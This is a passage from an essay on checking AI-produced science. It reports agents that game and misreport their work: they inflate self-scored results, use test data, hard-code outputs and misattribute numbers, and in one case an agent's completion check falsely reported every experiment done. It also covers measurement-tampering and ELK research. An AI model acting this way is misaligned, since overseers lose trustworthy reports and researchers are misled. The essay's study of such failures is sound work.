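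The chemists made no new measurements. They found the fault using the diffraction patterns that A-Lab's team had published and their own knowledge of which disordered compounds already existed. If the team had published only a list of compounds, somebody would have had to make them all again to find the fault.

### Experts reading Kosmos

Kosmos, a system built by Edison Scientific, takes a data set and a research goal and spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, searching the literature and proposing hypotheses. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers, far more than a scientist could check line by line. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (*Kosmos*, 2025) measured its accuracy by giving expert scientists 102 statements from three of its reports. Without seeing the code or papers behind a statement, the experts marked it as supported if their own analysis reproduced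 it or they found support for it in the literature, and as refuted if they got a different result.

| Type of statement | Number (implied by the percentages) | Judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature review | 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 79.4% |

The statements that combine data with literature are the closest to theories, and the experts rejected eight of the 19. With so few statements, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from a third to four-fifths. Edison's own researchers also chose the three reports, which they call representative. The pattern still makes sense, because another analyst can catch a wrong calculation by failing to reproduce it, but repeating the analysis may not reveal a wrong interpretation if the calculations behind it are all correct.

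In one run, Kosmos analyzed measurements of brain chemicals from mice that had cooled to about 22 °C and suffered smaller brain injuries. It concluded that the cold brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. A human team had reached the same conclusion from the same data in then-unpublished work. For the 15 chemicals that changed most, the two analyses agreed almost perfectly on the size of the change (R² = 0.998, where 1 is perfect). This is good evidence that Kosmos calculated correctly, but it doesn't test the data, because a fault in the chemical measurements would have shifted both analyses together.

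Kosmos then went further than the human team and argued that the brains were not also making new nucleotides, because the amounts of the finished chemicals did not follow the amounts of their ingredients. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data could not settle this, because the measurements showed how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast the brain was producing it. Kosmos's claim may be true, but testing it would take a new experiment that follows the chemicals over time.

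### What the logs reveal

Kosmos links each statement to its source. Luthra and colleagues' Brookhaven agents kept complete transcripts, and the team cites three studies of what can go wrong when readers see only the finished paper.

The earliest of these studies, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that run computer experiments and write papers about them. It used an invented task so that the systems could not have seen it in training. Each example was a row of coloured shapes, and the system had to build a program that learned a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red".

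One experiment checked whether two AI systems cheated by using the test answers. The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of those answers at random, so a system that hadn't used them could not be expected to score above 80% or 70%. A higher score would have suggested cheating, but neither system did this. However, both sometimes made up their own data, or used only part of the data supplied, without saying so in the paper. Both also chose which experiments to report partly by their scores on the test data, even when the same experiments had done badly in training or validation. This is the same problem as foreknowledge, because the reported result has already passed the test.

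Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for such faults. With only the finished paper, it was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. Reading the papers more carefully would not have helped much, because many of the faults were not visible in them.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) tested AI agents on real research questions. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine AI agents received these conditions in advance, along with the original paper, its code and data, and had no time limit. All the experiments ran on computers. None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check.

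The most common faults were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85) and claims of work that the agent had not completed (68). In 23 papers, the agent had used data during development that should have been kept for the final test. Outright invention was rarer, with hard-coded results in two papers.

Lee and colleagues also read the full records of 64 runs and found that the agent had been too easy on its own work in 58 of them. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned to test four kinds of mathematical function at two sizes each, but its launch script left out one of the sizes. The agent then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished. The program took its list of experiments from the launch script instead of the plan, so it reported 41 out of 41 complete, although four planned experiments had never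 started. The agent relied on this result in its later reviews. A check built from the plan would have caught the omission.

### Right number, wrong experiment

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same files, tracing 256 numbers from 18 of the papers back to the agents' results. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the files, but they came from a different experiment, measure or run than the one the paper described, which suggests that most were misreported rather than fabricated. An agent might, for example, report one model's accuracy as another's.

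Searching the files for a number can catch an invented one, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this search would miss 87–95% of the misattributed numbers, because those numbers are in the files. To catch them, a checker has to work out which run each number came from.

The figure of 114 failures is uncertain because it comes from a single AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, which was also the highest-scoring agent in the study. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had another company's model grade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had, although it ranked the companies' agents in the same order. If the pass count also doubled across all 135 papers, about two-thirds would still fail, so it seems safe to conclude that most were unreliable.

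Inspecting records this way is possible only if somebody keeps and releases them. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working systems and found that code had been released for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%.

Inspecting logs tests whether a paper accurately reports the work behind it, and these studies show that AI-written papers often don't. But even a complete log can't show whether the work itself got the world right. A perfect log of Tycho's work on Mars would have listed every sighting and correction in order, and accurately recorded the wrong solar distance each time he used it. The agents in these studies had no physical apparatus, so the studies don't show how often a calibration error would go undetected in an accurate log.

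### Agents that score themselves

The third study, *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), gave agents published scientific models, such as programs that recognise minerals or forecast forest carbon, and asked them to produce better ones. In a pilot with 12 tasks, the agents worked with the original files and reported their own scores, and in five tasks they badly inflated the results. Some tested only on an easy part of the data, and others used the test data to choose their model, changed the scoring method or wrote the desired outputs into the program.

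Zhong and colleagues then split the work among three agents. The agent that improved the model saw only the training and validation data, a second scored the result on hidden test data, and a third, the auditor, read the full record for signs of cheating. In the main study of 25 tasks, the auditor flagged no runs. Different models repeated half of the audits and agreed. The same kinds of auditor had caught every known case of cheating from the pilot, so the lack of flags probably isn't due to an inability to detect cheating.

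It is harder to say which change reduced the cheating, because people had also repaired the data splits, clarified the scoring and reproduced each published result before the main study. Any of these could have helped, since vague rules leave more room for cheating. Separating the jobs is still the change most likely to matter for a laboratory, because an agent can't tune its work to data it has never seen.

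The agents beat the published model on all 20 benchmarks, with an average gain of 10.4% for the best agent. The gains came almost entirely from routine engineering, such as adjusting the learning rate or making the network larger. The hidden data confirmed that the agents' models predict better. But like the network that predicted orbits from five wrong laws of gravity, these models could predict well without having learned anything true about minerals or forests.

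An agent can also mislead without breaking any rule. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 study called InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best for each data set, and said little or nothing about the selection. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the researchers corrected for this selection. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, for example, the best of 20 identical runs will typically score about 1.9 points above the average.

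Another check is to ask people who know the problem better than the agent does. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished conference papers and had the researchers who wrote those papers judge the results. The agents handled the engineering but made little scientific progress, and the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but the agents could not have looked up the answers, and the judges had already spent months on the same questions.

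### Proofs and their premises

In mathematics, a program can catch a wrong argument without experts or experiments. An AI system writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the program checks that each line follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. Ding and colleagues class such proof checkers as sound, meaning that they never accept an invalid proof. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why the author believed it. For this one step, the chance that the AI and the checker share an error is close to zero, lower than for any other method described so far.

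People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Suppose an AI system tries to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, an unsolved problem, but its definition of "prime" accidentally includes every odd number. The statement is then trivial to prove, and the checker will correctly accept the proof. The definitions people have to read are usually far shorter than the proof.

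Much of mathematics is not yet in a formal language, and checking it is less reliable. In Google DeepMind's system Aletheia, one program writes proofs in ordinary language and another looks for flaws. In February 2026 mathematicians gave AI systems ten unpublished research problems, and Aletheia solved six, the best result. Because the problems had been kept secret, the systems could not have seen them beforehand. But the program that reviews Aletheia's proofs is itself a language model, so it doesn't offer the guarantee that Lean does. Thang Luong, who leads the project, expects AI to produce proofs faster than mathematicians can read them and wants automatic checking to become standard.

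Science can use this method for one of the eight steps, deriving the prediction. A proof checker could confirm that a predicted value follows from a theory and its stated assumptions, and so catch errors like the one Hopf found in Einstein's thesis. But Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age would have passed, because his mathematics was sound and only his assumptions were wrong.

### What people would lose without AI checkers

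AI systems did much of the checking described above. Lee and colleagues' AI judge graded 135 papers four times each, including their code and logs, in about 63 hours, or less than half an hour per paper. Human experts would have needed far longer, and most of the papers would probably have gone unread. AI also catches human mistakes, as when an agent at Brookhaven used a calibration sample to correct the distance its supervising scientist had supplied.

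Some of this work can be done without a language model. Statcheck, a conventional program, recalculates the p-values (a measure of statistical significance) in psychology papers from the numbers printed beside them. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, it has checked about 250,000 p-values, and around half of the papers contained at least one that did not match. People wrote and reviewed those papers, but the errors survived because hardly anyone repeats such arithmetic by hand.

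Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a similar program for AI-written papers. It looks for a reported number in the result files, scores how well the surrounding words identify the source, and compares that score with the scores for nearby decoy numbers. It certified 85 of the labelled numbers, and people agreed with 78 of them. But it certified only 23% of the numbers it examined, and most of the rest were traceable too. A language model with the same evidence found more of the traceable numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

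A laboratory that banned AI from checking would therefore lose coverage more than reliability. It could keep the conventional program's certifications but would have to check the other three-quarters of the numbers by hand. A sensible compromise is to let AI search for errors and let people or conventional software decide which numbers to trust. A false error report wastes an hour of somebody's time, but treating a model's approval as proof lets through any mistake the model shares with the author.

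This arrangement can catch only errors that leave a trace. Luo and colleagues cite the SPOT benchmark, on which language models could not reliably detect errors in scientific manuscripts.

### Has any of the four routes exposed a false AI theory?

| Case | What AI did | Who found the faults | New physical measurement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver fibrosis drugs | Chose three of the five candidates | Scientists testing liver cells | Yes |
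| A-Lab | Proposed recipes, ran the robots, identified the products | Outside chemists | No |
| Kosmos | Analysed data, read papers, interpreted both | Expert scientists | No |
| Papers in *Into the Unknown* | Every step, in computer experiments | An AI judge, then people reading the logs | No |
| Self-scored models | Improved the models and reported the scores | Researchers | No |

None of these cases involves a false AI theory that fitted the known data well and was then proved wrong by a precision measurement, a new instrument, an untried condition or a conflict between sciences. One of Co-Scientist's ideas did fail when tested in liver cells, but it was a guess about a single drug and had no record of successful predictions.

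A-Lab comes closer, because its predicted structures seemed to fit the diffraction data but were wrong. However, the chemists found the errors by interpreting the existing data better, and many of the original fits were poor. The hurricane experiment resembles a test under untried conditions, but the strong storms were already on record, and the researchers had deliberately withheld them from the weather model. The model also didn't provide a theory of storms that anyone had believed.

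One reason is that few AI systems have faced such a test. Ding and colleagues found nine systems in their sample that ran the whole loop from hypothesis to result and back. Only one of them used an outside measurement within the loop to validate its results, and it predates today's language models. Most systems in the sample do research on AI, so laboratories in other sciences may do better. Many AI-written papers also fail at an earlier stage. For example, reviewers can reject a paper whose numbers come from the wrong run without making any new observations.

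A false theory that fits all the data, with accurate logs and correct arithmetic, would pass every check in the table that did not involve a new measurement, as Ptolemy's astronomy would have. The absence of such a case is therefore not reassuring. Scientists can't estimate how many such theories AI systems have already produced until they test a fair number of AI-produced theories in ways that the systems did not choose.

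## What would it take to keep experiments and measurements under human control?

To learn how many false theories AI systems have produced, scientists need measurements that those systems can't influence. Most faults in AI-produced science so far look like mistakes or carelessness. AI safety researchers have studied a harder case, in which an AI system controls what its overseers see, and some of their findings also apply to honest mistakes.

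### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI considers many possible sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted footage people like. Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge only the footage, and they will approve a sequence that loses the diamond if the footage still looks right. A search for good footage can find such a sequence even if the AI has no wish to deceive them.

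A laboratory would be in the same position if it rewarded an AI system for experiments whose readings agreed with a theory. The system could succeed by finding a true theory or by making the readings look right, which is measurement tampering, and the laboratory could not tell which from the readings alone.

Christiano and colleagues favour having many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them. Sensors that work against today's systems may fail against more capable ones, and the researchers think it dangerous to depend on adding sensors faster than an AI system can find ways round them. They would prefer to ask the AI what happened. If it can correctly predict what a camera will record, even when the footage is misleading, it must in some sense have worked out what really happened.

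Christiano and colleagues considered training a "reporter", an extra part of the AI that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would train it on simple cases where they already knew the answer. But two different reporters would do equally well in training. One gives the answer the AI has worked out, and the other gives the answer a person would reach from watching the footage. They disagree only when the footage would fool a person, which is when people most need the reporter. Christiano and colleagues tried several ways to get only the first kind, and found a possible failure in each.

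This is a good reason not to settle doubts about an experiment by asking the system that ran it. The system might give an honest account of the apparatus, or it might give only what a competent scientist would infer from the data, which adds nothing to the data.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* instead proposes checking whether a reading has its normal cause. A diamond normally stays in the picture because light keeps reflecting off a diamond that hasn't moved. If the AI's internal calculation produces the same picture in another way, people should investigate, even if they don't know what happened. The plan requires a precise definition of "explanation", which the researchers did not yet have, and a way to find explanations inside a large neural network, which they thought might be impossible.

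### Four sets of test cases

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four text datasets. Each text came with several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer that the detector never saw in training. In the "trusted" examples, the measurements always matched the true answer. In some of the "untrusted" examples, every measurement was yes but the true answer was no. The detector had to tell these false successes from real ones.

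The first collection contained short computer programs in which a diamond might or might not remain in a vault. It had 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 40% were real successes and 10% were false ones. The second contained stories about an AI with a profit target, and the measurements were GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find. In the third, the task was to decide whether a text met a certain condition from how another model had rewritten it. The last contained programs measured by their test results, and some that passed every test were wrong.

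A detector's score was how often it ranked a real success above a false one when both were picked at random, so guessing would score 0.5. The researchers' new techniques beat simple methods on most of the collections but fell short of the best possible performance. On the programs with tests, which most resemble a problem engineers actually face, the simple methods did better than most of the new techniques.

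The best technique for the stories learned from examples where the measurements disagreed. If one sensor reads yes and another reads no, something has probably interfered with one of them, and similar signs of interference may appear when all the sensors read yes. Laboratories could use this idea without machine learning by keeping the readings that disagree. Software that averages the readings from three thermometers, or drops the one that disagrees, throws away the best clue that something is wrong.

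These benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest, and few other researchers used them at first. Roger and colleagues created the mismatches themselves instead of training an AI to tamper, the detectors in their main results were built on models with at most 7 billion parameters, and no physical instrument was involved. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well anyone could detect tampering by a current system. They suggest that detection is hard enough that a laboratory should try to keep some instruments out of the system's reach.

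### Who has proposed what

Several documents from 2026 discuss how to test the output of AI science. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) sets out a two-year plan for linking automated laboratories. The White House's *Science A New Golden Age* (2026) recommends changes to American research policy. *What Happens When Science Becomes Faster Than Peer Review?* (Yglesias, 2026) summarises proposals by the researcher Belinda Mo, and Google DeepMind's essay on the shortage of testing capacity also makes proposals.

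| Proposal | Who makes it | Main aim | Effect on independence from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open public facilities to people testing AI hypotheses | Google DeepMind | Capacity | Good, if people choose and run the tests |
| National networks of automated laboratories | Google DeepMind; the White House | Speed | Uncertain |
| AI agents that rerun published analyses | The White House | Cheap error-checking | None for the measurements |
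| Prizes for replicating or disproving influential papers | The White House | Reproducibility | Good, if somebody measures again |
| Complete records of AI-run research | Mo; Ferreira da Silva and colleagues | Auditing | Indirect |
| Separate measurements before an agent takes a high-consequence action | Ferreira da Silva and colleagues | Catching an agent's mistaken beliefs | Good |
| Training periods without agents | Google DeepMind | Scientists' judgement | Indirect |

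Only one of these aims directly at independence from AI. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues point out that an agent can reason correctly from a mistaken picture of the world, so they want people to check its most consequential actions against measurements the agent doesn't control. They give the idea one sentence, and none of the 18 milestones in their plan is specifically about it. The closest is a general milestone on "verification and validation across the lifecycle".

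### The Genesis Mission

The largest American programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect supercomputers, AI systems, scientific instruments and data into a single platform. The department's 17 national laboratories employ about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff and receive roughly $20 billion a year. By December 2025 the department had signed agreements with 24 organisations, including leading AI companies. According to the White House, the mission has invested in 14 projects on robotics, automated laboratories and autonomous control of large experiments.

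The mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. This goal could work against independent testing, depending on how the government measures productivity. If it counts discoveries, a year spent showing that a popular theory is false would look unproductive.

The White House report recognises that checking results has not become cheaper as fast as producing them, and it calls for a "verifier" as large and rigorous as the new system for generating discoveries. This verifier would consist mostly of AI agents that read a paper, rebuild its software, rerun the analysis and compare the output with the published claims. They could catch many of the faults that researchers found in AI-written papers, such as numbers that didn't match the code. But they would still approve a correct analysis of readings from a badly calibrated instrument.

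The prizes are more promising because somebody might win one by repeating the experiment. The National Institutes of Health has also started an agency-wide initiative on replication. Both respond to replication failures that predate AI agents. According to the report, other researchers failed to replicate between half and two-thirds of the psychology studies they tried to repeat. The prizes and the initiative would still help with AI-produced theories, as long as the people repeating an experiment don't get their calibration and analysis from the original AI.

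The report also describes a possible market in which AI agents bid for replication work, hire an automated laboratory over the internet, and receive signed results within hours. Human experts would settle only the ambiguous cases, so AI could propose, test and certify other claims without any person looking closely. If the AI systems proposing and testing a claim shared an error, the result would usually seem clear, so experts would not be asked to review it. The White House says no mature version of this market exists yet.

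### Paying for speed

Much of the new money goes into automation. The National Science Foundation is funding a network of automated laboratories that researchers can operate remotely. Google DeepMind puts the funding at $100 million and the White House at an initial $380 million, perhaps because they count different programmes. Private investment is larger. According to Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, Lila Sciences has raised about half a billion dollars and Periodic Labs raised $300 million in its first round.

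A robot may test a theory as well as a person does, and it doesn't get tired or hope for a particular answer. The larger concern is that automated laboratories may share the same models and code. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that most deployed agents depend on a small number of commercial models. They also want laboratories to share tested workflows as packages that agents can download. This would save a great deal of work, but a second laboratory trying to confirm a result might then use the first one's model and analysis code, and repeat its mistake.

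Laboratories can safely share a standard way to connect instruments, and this may even help by making it easier to bring in a second instrument. Sharing calibrations and analysis code is riskier, so a laboratory checking another's result should use its own.

People still carry out many of the important physical tests. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues looked at the best-known cases in which laboratories confirmed hypotheses from AI agents, and people had run the physical experiments in every one. These tests are independent of the AI largely because automation is unfinished. That independence will shrink as automation improves unless somebody decides to preserve it.

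Google DeepMind's proposal to open public facilities could preserve some human control. Research bodies would rent bench space or instrument time to scientists who want to test computational predictions. The essay containing the proposal focuses on the queue for testing, so it doesn't say that people should choose the tests or analyse the results without AI, but a facility could add those conditions. *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, an essay by someone who works in philanthropy, argues for moving public money from ideas towards microscopes, X-ray sources and other shared equipment, partly because such equipment can test many hypotheses and the funder doesn't have to bet on one. Equipment that wasn't designed around a particular theory is also less likely to share that theory's assumptions.

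Google DeepMind already funds some tests. It has set up a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London, and it gives independent scientists money and access to Co-Scientist to test hypotheses that the agent helped produce. This is not an outside check on Co-Scientist, because the company that benefits from good results decides whom to fund. The experiments may still be excellent, and the source of funding does not change how liver cells respond. The arrangement would be closer to an outside check if the company gave the money to a separate body that picked the hypotheses, designed the tests and published every failure.

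### Records and signatures

Mo wants research systems to save a complete record automatically, including prompts, outputs, model versions, settings, code changes and the links between data and conclusions. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues would add human approvals and the hardware that ran each calculation. They also want a record of any data that an instrument discards and why.

A particle collider cannot record every reading it rejects, but it can keep a random sample. The CMS experiment already stores a small share of its collisions at random. Physicists can use that sample to see what the triggers normally reject, although it is far too small to contain many examples of a rare process.

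Google DeepMind suggests a "Human-AI Interaction Card" that lists the prompts and outputs behind a paper's main insights. It would be easier to read than a full log but less useful for finding errors, because somebody has to decide which exchanges were important. *Recursive Oversight Decomposition* proposes splitting an AI-produced claim into pieces of evidence that people can check. This could expose a hidden assumption, but not a wrong number that the checkers also believe.

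Records keep an experiment under human control only if people can read them. At Brookhaven, another AI system did most of the reading. A laboratory would need to decide in advance which parts of the record a person must inspect, such as the calibration and the list of rejected runs.

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues also call for signed records that nobody can alter, and for hardware that can prove which computation it ran. Their purpose is to let one institution trust another's computing. The same technology could protect raw measurements:

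1. A chip inside the detector calculates a short fingerprint of each data file as soon as the detector records it.
2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that never leaves the chip.
3. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file came from that detector and hasn't changed since.
4. If the chip also numbers the files, a gap in the numbers shows that one is missing.

This would prevent an AI system from quietly editing or dropping data after the measurement, but it would not reveal a wrong calibration or a mislabelled sample.

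### Instrument time without AI

A more direct measure would be to reserve some time on important instruments for tests that people choose, run and analyse without AI. Neither Ferreira da Silva and colleagues nor Google DeepMind proposes this, or permanent laboratories dedicated to repeating AI-produced results. The NIH initiative comes closest to such laboratories, though its purpose is to improve replication in general.

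The amount of time could be small. If an X-ray beamline runs for 5,000 hours a year, 5% of its time is 250 hours, enough for five campaigns as long as the 50-hour one at Brookhaven. Facility staff could choose theories from a public list and use conventional software. They would have to publish the results whether or not they supported the theory, since publishing only confirmations would make AI-produced theories look better supported than they are.

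A single facility could start doing this alone. Plans that need many institutions to cooperate tend to move slowly. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues reviewed the 14 milestones from their network's earlier plan after a year and found none complete. They rated six as partly achieved and seven as open, and had rewritten the other one.

The rule would also have to define "without AI". It should exclude the system that produced the theory, other general-purpose language models, and any machine-learning software that could bias a reading towards the theory's prediction. It can allow spreadsheets and conventional programs that fit a curve by a known formula.

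### Will people still know how?

Reserved instrument time is useless if nobody can run the instrument. The outside chemists who corrected A-Lab were able to because they could interpret diffraction patterns themselves. If the next generation of chemists always leaves this to software, a similar mistake could go unnoticed.

In an essay, Google DeepMind warns that agents could prevent young scientists from developing the judgement to use them well. It suggests periods of training without agents, just as mathematics students still prove theorems unaided. The essay gives no data on how large the problem is.

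Some of the best evidence comes from a 2025 medical study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues. They studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

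Before they started using AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Loss of skill is only one possible explanation. The study was observational, and the patients before and after were different people. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Three months is a short time for experts to lose a skill, and they may instead have become less attentive when they knew AI would help with other patients. Nobody has shown that scientists who operate microscopes or analyse X-ray patterns respond the same way.

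Still, the fall of about a fifth in the doctors' detection rate gives a rough idea of how much a human-only test could weaken. If the human-only test in the earlier example, which catches 60% of false theories, weakened by the same proportion, it would catch only 47%. Adding it to an AI-assisted test with a c of 0.2 would then raise the chance of exposing a false theory from 76% to 87%, rather than to 90%. A weakened human test is therefore still worth having, as long as its errors are separate from the AI's.

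If experienced doctors can get worse this quickly, agent-free periods during training won't be enough. Working scientists would need regular practice too, which they could get by running the tests during reserved instrument time. Leonel, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, argue that the question is how people can stay meaningfully engaged with AI systems they can't see into, not only whether people are present. Someone who spends the day approving an agent's requests is present, but is much less likely to notice a bad request than someone who ran the same instrument alone last month.

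### Random checks and chosen tests

Yglesias reports Mo's estimate that, if human checking capacity stays the same, the gap between what agents produce and what people can check could grow 250- to 30,000-fold in five years. The wide range shows how speculative the estimate is, but even a 250-fold increase would rule out checking every claim by hand. Mo proposes that software handle routine checks, people inspect random samples and suspicious cases, and high-stakes claims get a full review.

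Random samples are good for judging an AI system. Suppose a system makes 1,000 claims, 50 of which are false, and a laboratory tests a random 5% of them with a test that catches 95% of false claims. The chance of catching any particular false claim is 0.05 × 0.95, or 4.75%. The chance of catching at least one of the 50 is

1 − (1 − 0.0475)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.91.

A laboratory would therefore have a 91% chance of finding at least one false claim after 50 tests. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims were false, the chance would be about 39%.

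Some of the claims that fail will be true. If the test also wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, the laboratory should expect about 2.4 correct rejections and 2.4 false alarms among its 50 tests. Condemning a system on those results would be unfair. A second, separate test of each failed claim would take about five more tests and remove most of the false alarms.

People should choose the sample of claims to test only after the system has finalized all its claims. Otherwise, it could take more care over the 5% that will be tested than over the rest.

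Random sampling works much less well for a foundational theory, one that many later claims rely on. If a system produces a single false foundational theory, the same 5% sample has only a 4.75% chance of exposing it. The laboratory could test 50 minor claims and find them all correct without ever testing the theory they rely on.

Testing the minor claims may not reveal that a theory is false, even when they follow directly from it. Suppose somebody had checked a random 50 of Ptolemy's predictions of planets' positions with the naked eye. Nearly all the predictions from a well-adjusted version of his system would have been correct, and the checks would have made people more confident that the Earth stands still. A test of one particular consequence, the phases of Venus, exposed the theory because its rivals predicted different phases.

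Random checks therefore measure how reliable the AI is on ordinary claims. For foundational theories, people need to choose tests that the theory might fail. This need not add many tests. If five of the 1,000 claims are foundational, giving each three separate tests adds 15 to the original 50, although the added tests will often be harder and more expensive.

Somebody has to recognise which theories are foundational, and this may not be obvious at first. Complete records would help by showing which later claims depend on which earlier ones. A laboratory could require a chosen test once, say, 20 other claims rely on a theory. It should also require one before agents in another laboratory start building on the theory, because any error would be harder to trace after that.

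Ferreira da Silva and colleagues argue that an agent's freedom should depend on the cost, risk and reversibility of its actions, and should increase only as evidence of its reliability builds up. Random checks can provide that evidence for routine work. Even an excellent record shouldn't exempt a system's foundational theories from testing, because false theories can still produce minor successes.

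### Cost, speed and sensitivity

Human-run tests are expensive because they need the setup time and specialists that agents saved at Brookhaven. If a session without AI costs three times as much as one with it, running 5% of sessions that way raises the total cost by 10%. A large facility can afford this, but a small laboratory would find it harder. Scientists also already struggle to get enough time on popular instruments, and reserving hours for these tests leaves less time for other work unless funders pay for more capacity.

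Errors are expensive too. The White House cites an estimate that irreproducible results in preclinical biomedical research misdirect $28 billion a year. Better testing would save only an unknown part of that, but a 10% surcharge on some experiments still looks reasonable by comparison, especially if laboratories spend it on testing the theories that most other work depends on.

Delay is a stronger objection in some fields than in others. In a competitive field, a laboratory that waits for a human-run test may lose to one that doesn't. *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI* reports that China is building more than 90 very large research facilities. During an epidemic, people could also die while scientists wait. But scientists can keep using a theory while they test it, marking it as provisional and keeping a list of the claims that depend on it. The delay may also be small where most of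 the time goes on growing cells or waiting for a reaction, because these take just as long when an agent supervises them.

The most difficult objection is that tests without AI may be too weak. Scientists can address this by running tests both with and without AI, provided the human-run test can detect the effect at all. When the signal is too faint or the data arrive too fast for that, the best remaining choice is a small, independently developed program, trained on data from the instrument itself, which people check by injecting their own signals. Scientists should be less confident in a theory that has passed only tests of this kind, and they should say so when they publish it.

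People also make mistakes, and an AI checker may make fewer. Yglesias argues that people should still make the final decision because institutions can hold them responsible, not because they check better. A journal can ask a scientist to explain a result, and a university can investigate her. That is a good argument for having people sign off on results, but there is a separate reason to keep measurements in human hands. Even if people are less accurate than the AI, they can catch some of the mistakes it misses, provided their own mistakes differ from its mistakes often enough.

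The White House report expects that science no single person fully understands, checked by systems no single person fully audits, will be more reliable than anything people have built before. It may be right, but to find out, someone would have to compare some of that science with measurements that did not come through the same systems.
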